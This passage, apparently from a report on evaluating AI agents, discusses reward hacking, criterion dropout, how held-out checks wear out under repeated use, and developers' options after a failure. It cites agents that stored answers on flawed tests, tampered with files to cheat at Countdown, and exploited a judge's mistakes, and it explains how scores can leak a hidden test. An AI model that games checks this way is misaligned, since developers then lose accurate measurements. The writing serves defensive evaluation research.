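They measured progress with a stronger judge that played no part in training, on benchmark questions the model had not trained on. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, the average scores late in training were:

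| Criteria removed | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | Not tested |

Removing about half of the criteria gave the best results for this model. Removing 60% gave a slightly worse score than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

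Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so a developer who stopped it at the right moment would have done far better than one who used dropout and kept training. But finding that moment would have required consulting the stronger judge repeatedly.

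The evidence for the smaller gains is weak, because the researchers ran nearly every set-up only once. When they repeated the dropout run on a four-billion-parameter medical model, the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the two-point medical gain in the table, so the seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit. Grouping raised the eight-billion-parameter model's late scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. In the repeated medical set-up, though, one run of ordinary dropout beat both runs with grouped removal.

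Developers could apply the same method to the clauses of a standard, but they would have to keep some terms in the reward at every training step. If a step left out a car's reward for progress, the car might score best by staying parked. Yang and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria as a possible extension.

Dropout also doesn't replace a held-out check. Every criterion returns at some later step, so the agent eventually trains on all of them. The same judge scores them each time, so the agent can still exploit the judge's mistakes. A developer who wants held-out criteria has to keep some out of the reward permanently.

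### How a check wears out

A held-out check loses value when its results influence what the developer does next. The simplest case is choosing the agent with the highest score. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents that all handle 80% of situations correctly, and tests each one on 100 held-out situations. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of four points, so the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. If the developer releases that agent and reports its score, the figure will be about seven points too high.

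Statisticians can correct for this if the developer decided on all 20 agents before testing any of them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the correction fails if each result shapes the next agent. The paper calls this kind of test reuse adaptive, and its examples include tuning a model's settings, deciding when to stop training, and competitions where entrants submit repeatedly to the same test.

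An extreme case shows how much scores can reveal about a held-out check. Suppose the check has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about them submits 100 sets of random answers and receives a score for each set. The developer reverses every set that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question. Each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and taking the majority combines that information. The combined answers will get about 79% of these questions right, but only 50% of any new ones.

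Dwork and colleagues derive a limit on this kind of wear. Let β be the chance that a fresh check gives a misleading result. If the developer has already received k yes-or-no answers from the check, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the chance of a misleading result is at most

2ᵏ × β.

If β is one in a million, the limit is about one in 1,000 after ten answers. After 20 answers it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Reporting a score from 0 to 100 weakens the guarantee much faster, because each report can take 101 values and three reports have more than a million possible combinations. This is a worst case, and the check may stay useful for longer, but it is a good reason for whoever runs the check to report "pass" or "fail" and keep the score private.

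The held-out criteria wear out even more slowly if nearly every check passes. If at most one of a hundred checks fails, there are only 101 possible sequences of results, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ if any number could fail. One of the methods Dwork and colleagues propose relies on this.

Another method, called Thresholdout, compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. Otherwise, the developer gets the held-out performance with random noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

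These guarantees for held-out data ensure that a result would also apply to new examples from the same source, but not that the criterion measures the right thing. For example, Thresholdout could reliably confirm that a car's sensor reports the required distance even if the sensor is faulty.

Held-out criteria may also stop being a useful check after a single failure if the developer learns what the test was. A developer who is told that the car hit a vehicle that braked suddenly knows what to train for next. Car manufacturers strengthened the passenger's side once they knew a crash test would hit it, and they didn't need leaked scores to do so.

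### After a failure

The developer should first find out whether the check is at fault. Nine of the contest problems that Gabor and colleagues used had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. Codex stored answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. Some of the nine were almost impossible to pass honestly, so the failures reflect flaws in the tests as much as in the agent.

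If the check is sound, the developer can reject the agent, retrain it or seek a revision of the standard. Each response uses up some of the check's independence:

| Response | What the developer uses | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the agent | One "fail" verdict | It stays mostly intact, unless the developer keeps trying new agents until one passes |
| Change the training | Details of the failure | It becomes less independent with each round |
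| Add the failed tests to the reward | The tests themselves | The developer needs new ones |
| Revise the standard | The purpose behind the tests | The criterion becomes public, and agents can train on it |

Rejecting agents that fail the check reveals the least, but doing so repeatedly amounts to selection. Among many agents that have gamed the reward, one may pass by luck, just as at least one of ten vulnerable programs will probably get past an imperfect code checker. Agents trained on the same reward will often have the same flaw, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but the developer can't count on that.

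Retraining can remove the cause of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on a model that had learned to cheat at Countdown. The best was to remove the cheating examples from the demonstrations and retrain from the start. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems properly. This remedy used the true objective once, to clean the demonstrations.

Penalising tampering during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. This required checking the files after every attempt. Instructions not to cheat also reduced cheating, but the share of correct answers fell to zero with the stricter wording.

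Countdown is an easy case because its true objective is exact, so training on it gives an agent nothing new to game. The held-out check for a standard is usually another imperfect measure, so once it becomes part of the reward, an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

Adding tests to the reward doesn't reliably close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra visible tests that combined features, while keeping the hidden tests the same. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help if an agent is capable of the work but has had no incentive to do it, and can backfire if the work is too hard.

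They could measure this only because they had kept the hidden tests out of the visible set. If they had added the hidden tests to the reward, the measured gap might have disappeared with no way to tell whether the programs had improved.

Revising the standard does the most good for other people, since a published requirement to reject invalid programs would help everyone who builds a C compiler. An outside body would also decide whether the change was justified, which is important because a developer whose agent has just failed a test has a reason to ask for an easier one. But a revision can take years, and once the held-out criterion is part of the standard, agents will be trained on it. The developer then needs a new criterion, which becomes harder to find as the obvious ones are added to the standard.

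A developer can slow this process by dividing the held-out material into two parts, one for diagnosis, with full details of every failure, and one for the final decision, which returns only a pass or a fail. Splitting the material makes each test smaller and its results less precise. If an agent passes about 80% of situations, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points on a test of 200 situations and 4 points on a test of 100. Someone other than the developer should run the final check and record every attempt, because a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the tenth.
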